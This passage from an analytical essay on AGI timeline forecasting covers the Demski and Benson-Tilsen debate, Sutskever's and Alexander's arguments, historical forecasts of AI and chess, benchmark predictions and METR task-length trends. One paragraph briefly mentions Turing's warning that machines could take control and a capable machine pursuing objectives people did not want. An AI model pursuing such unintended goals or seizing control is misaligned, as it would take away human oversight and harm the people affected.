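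He also doubted that the weaknesses of language models were fundamental. A common complaint is that they need far more data than a person does. Demski cited the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers train models on about as much language as a human learns from. Some of those models had matched GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Benson-Tilsen was unimpressed because GPT-2 is very weak by today's standards.

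Someone watching the debate suggested that Demski could always find a fix for the latest weakness but should expect others that nobody had thought of yet. Demski answered that developers can try again after each failure. They also don't need to fix everything, because if AI systems become good enough at programming and routine research, those systems can speed up the search for whatever is missing.

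The two men disagreed most about this. Benson-Tilsen accepted that AI could speed up AGI research but thought a speedup of much more than a factor of two was unlikely. In his view, the ideas that matter come from long struggle with a problem, and most researchers never have one. A researcher with ten times as much spare time wouldn't have ten times as many. He also thought the leading companies were mostly working on something else, so speeding up their work wouldn't help much.

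Demski's two examples show that companies can find and adopt changes of a certain size within a few years. They don't show whether the missing changes are that size. One of Benson-Tilsen's arguments was that language models do badly on truly novel tasks, and Demski himself complained that models made basic logical errors when he asked them to prove new theorems. Since 2025, models have solved several of Erdős's problems, which weakens this argument. But an Erdős problem is precisely stated, and people can check a proposed proof, so solving one is different from inventing a new way for machines to learn.

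### No recipe, but five to twenty years

Ilya Sutskever's views show that a person can think transformative AI needs new ideas without concluding that it is far away. He was OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024 and then founded Safe Superintelligence, which has raised three billion dollars according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025).

In the podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that AI was returning to an "age of research" after about five years in which companies mainly scaled up a known recipe. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought the most fundamental problem was that models generalise much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He thought a student who did nearly as well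 after 100 hours would probably have the better career.

Sutskever said he had some promising ideas about this and was doing research to find out whether they were correct. When Patel asked how long it would take to build a system that learns as well as a human and then becomes superhuman, Sutskever answered "5 to 20" years, or roughly 2030 to 2045. He later clarified that scaling would keep improving models but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

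*Sutskever refuses to answer the Q how will AGI be built*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts this forecast with his occasional admissions that we don't know how to get to AGI, and asks what evidence supports it. The question is fair, since Sutskever didn't tell Patel how he arrived at the forecast, and investors in his company presumably hope that current methods will fall short and that a better one will come fairly soon. But admitting that nobody knows how to do something doesn't contradict a forecast of when people will do it.

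Bouchard also thought that AGI would need a new paradigm, and put the chance of AGI within seven years at well under 0.1%. Sutskever's forecast of five to twenty years, if spread evenly over that range, gives about 13% for the same period. The two agree that language models are not enough, but their probabilities differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so that premise can't account for much of either forecast.

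### Nine years since the transformer

Alexander tried to estimate how long a new paradigm would take. He listed the main discoveries that led to today's language models and asked which of them AGI would also use. He thought AGI would very likely use a neural network, because the human brain is one, and would probably use deep learning. Critics such as LeCun usually think the field went wrong later, with the transformer, the network design that language models have used since 2017.

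He then applied the Lindy–Gott rule to the time since each discovery. Nine years had passed since the transformer, so the median wait for an equally large advance is nine years, with a 25% chance of one within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dated to 2010, the median wait is sixteen years, with a 25% chance of one within about five. The table adds two other discoveries from his list.

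| If AGI needs an advance as large as | Years since then | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long chains of reasoning (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 83% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 53% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 38% |
| Networks with several layers (1967) | 59 | 20 years | 59 years | 14% |

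The forecast depends almost entirely on which row we choose. Alexander chose the middle two because the critics he had in mind think the problem lies there. Someone who thinks AGI will require abandoning deep learning altogether should use the last row, and can then expect a long wait without contradiction.

The rule also uses only the time since the latest advance and ignores how often advances came before. Alexander lists three advances at least as large as the transformer in the seventy years after 1956, counting the transformer itself. If such advances come at a constant rate, there is a 12% chance of another within three years. The same method gives a 13% chance of an advance as large as deep learning within five years. Both figures are about half of Alexander's 25%, although a rate based on two or three events could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

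The 25% figure may also be too low, because nobody can list an advance before recognising its importance. Few people in 2018 would have ranked the transformer with the invention of neural networks. If somebody published the next great idea in 2024, what remains is for people to notice it and make it work.

### From one advance to AGI

An advance as large as the transformer may not be the one that AGI requires. Nine years after the transformer, the critics still think something essential is missing. Suppose there is a 25% chance of another advance that large within three years, and a one-in-three chance that it supplies the missing piece. Then the chance of having that piece within three years is only about 8%.

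AGI might also need several advances. Suppose each takes a median of nine years and has the same chance of being found each year until it is found. The chance of getting one within ten years is then 54%. If AGI needs two, and people can't start on the second until they have the first, the chance of getting both within ten years is 18%. For three in sequence, it is 4%.

Alexander remarked that three to five years is about how long people who expect language models to become AGI think it will take. He was comparing his 25% point with what is presumably their central estimate. His median dates for the new paradigm are 2035 and 2042, well after 2030. Still, he was arguing against people who treat AGI as too remote to worry about, and a 25% chance of a major advance within five years would refute them if AGI followed quickly.

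### Harder ideas and more researchers

People may have found the easiest ideas first, so the next one could take longer. Alexander answered that fields also gain researchers over time, and that the two effects usually cancel out, so advances come at a roughly constant rate. He expected AI to advance faster than that, because the number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast and AI systems will soon help.

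The number of AI papers was growing by about 11% a year when Davidson wrote his report. If research effort keeps growing at that rate, researchers will do as much work in the next four and a half years as they did in the nine years since the transformer. An advance that needs that much work would then arrive in half the time the rule suggests. An advance that needs about two and a half times as much would still take nine years.

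But this counts every AI researcher as someone looking for a new paradigm. Later in the same essay, Alexander says companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms while scaling still works. If he is right, most of the new researchers are improving language models, and we can learn little from their number about how soon somebody will find an alternative. LeCun's and Sutskever's companies are exceptions. Extra researchers also help less if they think alike. When Patel asked Sutskever what people would gain by running many copies of him, Sutskever expected diminishing returns, because research needs people who think differently from one another.

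### How long a new method takes to use

Five years passed between the invention of the transformer and the release of ChatGPT. Alexander thought that people spent most of that time scaling up, which they wouldn't need to do again. If someone invented a new paradigm in 2030, any leading company willing to bet on it could quickly supply enough computing power to train a model the size of a human brain.

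This is a good reply to Bouchard's point about backpropagation's forty-year wait, because computers were far too slow for most of that time. The reply is weaker if the new method needs something other than computing power. AAAI's chapter on embodied AI argues that a system can't learn to act in the world by passively watching video. If that is right, a company that already owns the chips might still need years to build robots or realistic simulations and collect experience from them.

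Sutskever expected that when one company succeeds, others will learn that something different is possible but not how to do it. They would then need time to copy the method, which could delay them but wouldn't delay the first AGI.

Alexander's last argument, which doesn't use the Lindy–Gott rule, is that new paradigms have allowed scaling to continue in the past after an old one stopped turning scale into results efficiently. If language models stop improving, he wrote, companies will spend a few confused months trying proposals they already have, and progress will then continue at about the same rate. He concluded that we can forecast AI by extrapolating from language models even if they never become AGI themselves.

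The two changes of method Demski described fit this pattern, but companies and researchers made them while language models were still improving. A real stall could last months or decades, depending on whether one of the available proposals works. AI has been through several "winters", when others lost faith in the field after it had promised too much.

The rate of progress also depends on money. Demski thought companies couldn't keep increasing their spending on computing at the same pace beyond 2030 unless something extreme happened. If they hadn't built superhuman AI by then, he expected the chance of building it each year to drop sharply. On that view, progress would slow around 2030 even if somebody found a new paradigm in time.

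### Several ideas that nobody has

Benson-Tilsen's case against short timelines resembles the unknown-direction objection but is more careful. He argues that general intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas, which a computer doesn't contain by default, just as a pile of steel isn't a bridge. He sees no strong evidence that people already have all or most of these ideas. He concludes that our forecast of when AGI will come should be fairly uninformed, with some adjustment towards earlier dates, and that an uninformed forecast is "smeared out, aka 'long'".

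He argued that the abilities of language models should make us think both that people have invented something surprisingly general and that these abilities require less general intelligence than we had assumed. This was his answer to people who see the abilities as strong evidence that the ideas are already here. Demski roughly agreed, saying that he had expected such fluent conversation to come with much more real understanding.

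The last step of the argument goes from a "smeared out" forecast to a "long" one. For someone as confident as Demski, spreading out the forecast does mostly move probability to later dates. In 2025, the Lindy–Gott rule, counting from 1956, gave AGI a 7% chance of arriving within five years. Davidson's model gave about 1%, and assigning equal probability to every doubling of the wait between one year and a thousand years gives 23%. All three are far below Demski's 60%, so Benson-Tilsen was right that ignorance can't support that figure, and Demski needed good evidence that the main ideas were already in place.

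Ignorance doesn't support a very low figure either. Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the leading companies' current work would lead to AGI by 2030 at under 4%, and said he would have disagreed with an estimate of 15% too. The three uninformed forecasts fall on both sides of these numbers, so he also needed evidence. He offered his view that such ideas are rare and that the companies aren't looking for them.

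Neither man's forecast seems very stable. Demski said his median was decades away after talking to Benson-Tilsen, but only a few years away after talking to people who expected AGI soon.

### Obstacles that nobody can see yet

Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, argued in late 2024 that AI was progressing fast but still had a very long way to go. In *AI is Racing Forward*, he pointed out that people test AI on tasks that are easy to evaluate, such as passing the bar exam, which are also the easiest tasks to train it on. He added that nobody was trying to have an AI manage a classroom or turn round a failing team, so nobody could know what would go wrong.

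Newman imagined a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing. It seems about to win everything, until people notice that it has never faced an opponent or played with a teammate. They find that it follows a preprogrammed plan and can't react to anyone. Newman thought people may similarly have to reach the limits of current AI before they can even identify the next problem.

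Newman accepted that "none of this is proof" that AGI is far away. One reader replied that his argument showed only that the date was hard to predict, not that AGI wasn't near. The reader is right that an unseen obstacle could be small. But a forecast based on known obstacles still tends to be too early if it leaves some out. Newman's argument is therefore strongest against people who assume that nothing is missing, and much weaker against forecasters who have already allowed for surprises.

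Newman's best example also shows why unseen obstacles may not take long to overcome. He called o1's ability to sustain a long chain of reasoning arguably the biggest advance in AI's intelligence in the twenty months since GPT-4, and it had required a new way of training. If each unseen obstacle took twenty months to overcome, five in a row would take a little over eight years. Transformative AI would be very far away only if there were many more obstacles than that, or if some were much harder than the one o1 overcame.

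Another reader thought several of Newman's examples were problems of access. An AI can't reminisce with an old friend because it doesn't have their shared history, but people could provide much of that history by giving it their messages and photographs. Solving these problems doesn't require a new paradigm, but they can still delay the day when AI does most human work.

### Whether there is anything to do yet

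In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argues that even if the critics are right and AGI is thirty years away, we shouldn't conclude, as many people would, that there is nothing to do yet. He credits Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, with an example. If astronomers saw a spaceship and knew that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start thinking about it today. They wouldn't say that nothing could be done until the aliens were closer without first spending at least a few minutes checking whether that was true.

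The example works because it assumes a distant date. Unlike with AI, everyone knows when the aliens will land. AI has some chance of arriving much earlier, which is another reason to start. But people who wait may learn more about what kind of AI is coming, while the aliens might reveal nothing until they land.

The best reply to Russell is that early work may be wasted if nobody knows the method. The AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety, which Russell chaired with Vincent Conitzer, contains evidence for this. According to the chapter, most AI researchers five years earlier would have laughed at the idea of guiding an AI system by telling it in English to answer as a wise and peaceful person might. Someone who had designed detailed safeguards for the systems of 2015 would probably have had to start again.

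But the same chapter describes a problem that has outlasted several methods. People find it very hard to specify an objective correctly, so a capable machine may pursue something they didn't want. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that machines could be expected to take control. Work to describe such problems, train people to deal with them, or build institutions for that purpose is less likely to become useless when the method changes.

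Suppose preparing for AGI takes fifteen years, six for general work that is useful whatever the method and nine for work that depends on the method. If the method becomes clear ten years before AGI, people who wait until then to start will be five years short, while those who have already done the general work will finish with a year to spare. If the method becomes clear only five years before AGI, nobody will finish in time, but those who started early will be four years short instead of ten.

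If Alexander is right that companies could turn a new idea into AGI quickly because they already have the computing power, there will be little time for the work that depends on the method. The need for a new paradigm could therefore be a reason to do more of the general work in advance, even for someone who expects the paradigm to take decades.

People who doubt that current methods will lead to AGI disagree about what follows. LeCun isn't worried about AI wiping people out, according to Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026), but that reflects his view of the danger as well as of when AGI will arrive. In the AAAI survey, 70% of respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place, yet 82% wanted public control of any AGI that private companies develop. Benson-Tilsen wants people to put more effort into plans that would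 help only if AGI takes longer than ten years. He also wants everyone to immediately stop trying to build it, because he thinks even a roughly 0.1% chance of killing everyone is far too high.

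## AI forecasts made before a method was known

Nobody can say yet whether Demski or Benson-Tilsen is right about 2030. But researchers have been forecasting AI for about seventy years, and many of their dates have passed. If not knowing a method is a good reason to expect a long wait, the people who expected a long wait for that reason should mostly have been right. To check this, we have to find out whether a method was known at the time of each forecast.

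### Forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near AI. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, 27% said computers with adult human intelligence were at most 20 years away, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50 years. Although more than 50 years was the most common answer, most respondents expected such computers within 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* gives the median answer as 50 years, which pointed to 2022. Respondents seem to have had only five options, so some who chose 50 years may have meant 35.

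Most forecasters still put AGI in the future, so the 42% were probably right and everybody else was too early. The field had no method at the time. Michie wrote that nobody had an objective basis for predicting progress, and he thought people understood least the ability most central to intelligence, which was drawing general rules from examples. This supports the unknown-direction objection only weakly, because all 67 people were guessing about the same event. We also know very little about how the poll worked, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* leaves it unclear whether Michie even ran it.

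The poll doesn't fit the early researchers' reputation for wild optimism, which rests partly on a famous quotation. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in Life magazine that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, expected "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years.

Minsky probably never said what Darrach quoted him as saying. According to Muehlhauser, Minsky vehemently denied the quotation when he saw it in print, wrote a long rebuttal, and still called it "made up" in a 1997 interview. Bert Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, said that many of its quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald" and claimed that a robot could explore the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

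In 1967, Minsky wrote that within a generation the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, he was wrong by 1997. Herbert Simon forecast in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. His forecast is harder to judge because, in the same passage, he expected people to keep an advantage in operating earth-moving equipment and in services that depend on meeting face to face, so he may not have meant human-level AI.

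In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to take over the hardest problems in science would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any human in about 1994, give or take ten years, so his date had moved back sixteen years in eight. He also thought he could see a route. In 1962 he wrote that the main problem was perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because people could then match that of a human baby by spending many times as much.

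In 1977 John McCarthy, who had organised the Dartmouth workshop, said that further progress needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and would take "five to 500 years". If every doubling in that range is equally probable, the median is fifty years, or 2027, and there was a 15% chance of success within the first ten. McCarthy accepted the objection's first premise, that no method was known, but concluded that he couldn't say how far away the solution was. Minsky later claimed to have held the same view around 1970, but Muehlhauser found no record of this from before 1981.

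Muehlhauser found only one real period of optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to about 1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that did narrow commercial jobs such as configuring orders for computers. People often argue that today's AI forecasts must be too early because past ones always were. One wave of failed forecasts is evidence for that conclusion, but weaker evidence than repeated waves would be.

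### Computer chess

Chess players and chess programs both have ratings, so forecasters could see how far the programs had to go. In 1986 David Levy extended the trend in the programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985 and projected that a computer would reach the world champion's level in 1994. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an online discussion among chess programmers and players, reports this projection from a book by Levy and Monty Newborn and gives some details of a survey Levy conducted in 1989. The years named by the 43 participants had an average of 2005 and a median of about 2000. Levy's own answer was 2014, twenty years later than his 1986 projection.

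Deep Blue won in 1997, so the graph was about three years early and the median participant about three years late. Some people who extended the trend came closer, but others were as far off as the median participant. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who was building the machine that became Deep Blue, predicted 1994. Compute! (1990) reported that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery also expected a computer champion within four years. The trend's main advantage was ruling out very late dates such as Levy's, which pulled the average answer eight years past the right one.

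In 1989, Robert Hyatt, a computer scientist who wrote one of the strongest chess programs, gave 2000 as his forecast. By 1993 he had moved it to between 2010 and 2020, because he had puzzled for a couple of years over how programs could judge an isolated passed pawn. Such a pawn has no enemy pawns in its way but no neighbouring pawns to defend it, and it can win or lose a game. Hyatt could usually tell which, but a program couldn't search far enough ahead to do so. He concluded that programs already searched deeply enough but lacked knowledge.

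Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov four years later. Its builders had improved how it evaluated positions as well as how fast it searched, so Hyatt may have been partly right about what was missing. But he had moved his forecast back by at least ten years because he couldn't see how to solve one problem, and the goal was reached before his original date. An expert can correctly identify an unsolved problem but wrongly assume that it must be solved to reach the goal.

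Steven Edwards, another participant in the discussion, had bet 50 dollars in 1985 that a program would reach a rating of 2400 by the end of 1990. He won about a year early. He then bet double or nothing that a program would reach world champion strength by the end of 1995, but that took about sixteen months longer.

### Results that came early

Since then, people have built many benchmarks, or scored sets of tasks, so forecasters can learn within a year or two how well they did. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. By mid-2025 it could check 38 of their short-term questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall and that both underestimated AI progress. Both overestimated improvements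 in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their AI forecasts.

The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In 2022, the experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Events with an 8.6% chance happen about one time in twelve, so this result alone doesn't show that the experts were careless.

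Gold does look like a goal that people reached soon after having no clear method. The forecasters answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT and two years before it released its reasoning model o1. Language models and training by trial and error both existed in 2022, so arguably people only needed to combine old ideas, but that was easier to see in 2025. A forecaster in 2022 who gave gold a low chance because no existing system came close was using the unknown-direction objection, which failed within three years.

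Forecasters did better once the new method was working. In one survey, 421 people predicted how AI would do on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the survey's predictions with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
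|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, although the score had to rise twentyfold. By then o3 had already reached 24%. The worst miss was on Cybench, and the few dozen people who explained their answers give some idea why. Some wrote about how hard the tasks were instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would be reluctant to report high scores in hacking.

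Knowing the method may not explain the whole difference. The 2025 survey looked one year ahead instead of three, and it recruited respondents mainly through an AI newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030.

Experts can also underestimate a method they know. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to forecast the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. The difference from the 2026 forecast was only a few problems, because the section had fifteen. GPT-5.2 solved five, and the forecast amounted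 to about two. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one.

Scores on two later benchmarks rose even faster. Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest level, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to the technology outlet QbitAI. The two scores aren't strictly comparable because Epoch corrected the problem set in between and cut it from 50 problems to 43. The other benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a score of 0.5% for the best model in March 2026 and 62.7% for Astra in September.

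As far as outsiders can tell, neither rise needed a new paradigm. Models that reason at length existed before both benchmarks, and companies kept improving them. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, and 99.9% the same day when testers ran it with OpenAI software that manages what stays in the model's context. The software around the model therefore made a difference of 37 percentage points. But companies publish little about how they train their best models, so they may have used a new idea that they haven't described.

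### Driverless cars and radiologists

In September 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. At the end of 2024, they provided 0.27% of all ride-hailing trips in the United States. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving until 2022, said in October 2025 that such cars were "nowhere near done", and that cars with nobody at the wheel still relied on people watching from remote centres. LeCun made much the same point a year later.

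The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop deep learning, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Nine years later, hospitals still employed radiologists and demand for them had risen. Hinton has since said that he was talking about reading images and that he was wrong about the timing. His forecast was about performance, and a program that reads scans better than radiologists could still leave them most of their job, including deciding which scan a patient needs and discussing results with other doctors.

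In both cases people had a method. Cars were already driving themselves on public roads in 2016, and deep learning was good at recognising images. As with machine translation in the 1950s, the few remaining problems were the hard ones, although they looked like more of the same work. Much of the difficulty was in rare situations and in parts of the job that nobody had measured.

The goals that were reached late had a method in sight, while the Olympiad gold came early, though forecasters could see no method for it. This is the opposite of what the unknown-direction objection would lead us to expect. But people remember these forecasts because they failed, and the goals also differ. Anyone can check a proof or a program quickly and cheaply, and a system that fails can try again, whereas a self-driving car that fails may kill somebody.

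### Current forecasts of AGI

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts about AGI that the Forecasting Research Institute collected from its panel in April and May 2026. The Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also give an 80% chance, and their median year is 2047.

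The headline figure of 2050 therefore applies only if AGI arrives this century. Factoring in the 80% chance that it does, the probability of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, and it reaches 50% around 2057. These figures are approximate because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other.

The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which can differ from what will exist. In an earlier survey, panel members estimated what share of the panel would say that AI progress had been "rapid". The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these estimates as the chance of rapid progress, then revised its wording after critics pointed out the mistake, according to commenters on its *Introducing LEAP*.

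The table sets these forecasts beside several others.

| Who | When | What they were forecasting | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants at an AI conference | 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| AI Impacts' survey of researchers | 2022 | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | 2060 |
| The same survey, repeated | 2023 | The same | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | 2026 | AGI as defined above, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |
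| Forecasters on the website Metaculus | July 2026 | The first general AI system, including some physical skill | October 2032 |

The 2011 median comes from a footnote in MIRI's post and excludes five of the 35 participants. These five had varying degrees of confidence that human-level AI would never come. The other 30, mostly enthusiasts, made their forecast before almost all of modern deep learning, and their median was the same year that a broader panel of experts gave fifteen years later.

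Superforecasters have moved a long way towards the experts' view since 2022, while the experts have hardly moved. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree by 2050 that AGI existed. Experts gave 45.5%, though at most fifteen of them answered. The 2026 figures imply about 40% by 2047 for superforecasters and 40% by 2050 for experts, but the questions are too different for an exact comparison.

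The wording of a question can change forecasts more than several years of progress in AI. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every human occupation, which sounds close to doing every task. The median answer was 2116, almost seventy years later than the median for every task. People with a model of how AI would develop could hardly give such different answers, so many of the respondents were probably reporting an impression.

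In 2020, the median forecast on Metaculus put the first general AI system about fifty years away. By early 2025, the median was around 2031, about six years away. By mid-2026, it had slipped to October 2032, still about six years away. The AI Futures Project expects AGI around the same time or earlier. Its members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, has given a median of around 2031.

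80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and concludes that all of them shortened their estimates in recent years, but that none seems especially reliable. A group that keeps moving its date in the same direction probably changed it too slowly before. This is a reason to suspect that the remaining late forecasts are too late. However, Good's forecasts from the 1960s moved steadily later, and by the same reasoning he should have moved them much further.

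### What a trend can add

People can extend a trend without knowing how anyone will keep it going. Levy didn't need to know how to build Deep Blue to draw his graph, so trend extrapolation is the most direct answer to the claim that we can't forecast when a goal will be reached without knowing how to reach it. MIRI set two conditions for using it on AI. Progress on some measure has to be regular enough to extend, and a given level of that measure has to reliably indicate that the goal has been reached.

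Chess ratings met both conditions, because a program rated higher than the champion is by definition likely to beat the champion. In 1993 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge based his forecast of superhuman AI on the improvement of computer hardware, which met only the first condition. Ten years later he acknowledged that people might have enough hardware and still not know how to write the software.

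Forecasting is a recent case in which the ability being measured was itself the goal. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, people who extend trend lines had long predicted that AI would beat the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. In September 2026 an AI won a seasonal Metaculus tournament for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that in July the Institute had found AI systems level with superforecasters on its own test.

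*Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) describes language models as close to human performance at forecasting. A year earlier, the forecaster who wrote it had thought they might not be the right tool. He calls the tournament results more like exhibition matches than strict tests, and he works with one of the companies that build such systems. The trend in performance turned out to be a better guide than his doubts about the method.

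A trend can be fragile even when it measures the right thing, as forecasts for driverless cars show. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster expects self-driving cars to provide 2.2% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030, with their share about doubling each year. The median expert expects 7.3% in 2027, which would require the share to triple each year from 0.27% in late 2024. The superforecaster warns that a serious accident and tighter regulation could stop growth for a year. If growth otherwise followed his forecast, that pause would reduce the 2030 share to less than 9%.

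Trends can also accelerate. The forecasters who predicted 2025 benchmark results so well expected the combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion by the end of that year. Many assumed it would double or triple, but according to Epoch AI, it grew almost fivefold, to more than $30 billion.

AGI forecasters most often extend a trend from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest software task a model can complete at a chosen success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. In April 2026 the best model could do tasks of an hour and a half with 80% success. The median expert on the Institute's panel expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and eight hours by 2030. In May METR added a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that length keeps doubling every 4.2 months, a rate measured by the UK's AI Security Institute, it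 will pass eight hours before the end of 2026.

Nobody knows how long a task AGI would need to manage, but on an exponential trend this matters less than one might expect.

| Longest task AGI would need to manage | Date if the length doubles every 4.2 months | Date if it doubles half as fast |
|---|---|---|
| One month of a person's work | 2028 | 2030 |
| One year | 2029 | 2032 |
| Ten years | 2030 | 2035 |

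The tasks in the top and bottom rows differ in length by a factor of 120, but their dates in the first column differ by only about two and a half years. All the dates are well before the experts' 2050. So an expert who gives 2050 must either expect the trend to slow sharply or doubt that longer software tasks lead to AGI. Both positions are reasonable. METR says its current task set can't reliably measure ability on the longest tasks. Its tasks also cover software, while the Institute's definition covers every mostly non-physical occupation.

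Forecasters who agree about the trend can therefore still disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI cites the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. One crucial disagreement between them is about how well benchmark scores measure progress towards AGI, rather than how fast the scores will rise. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as accurately as people who expected such machines later, so the results gave neither group much reason to change its mind.

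Suppose two people agree that there is an 80% chance of AGI by 2031 if progress on longer software tasks leads to AGI, and a 5% chance if it doesn't. One is 50% confident that it does, and should put the chance of AGI by 2031 at about 43%. The other is 10% confident, and should put it at about 13%. Another year of rising scores on the same kind of task would do little to narrow their disagreement, but a test on work whose answers can't be checked quickly might.
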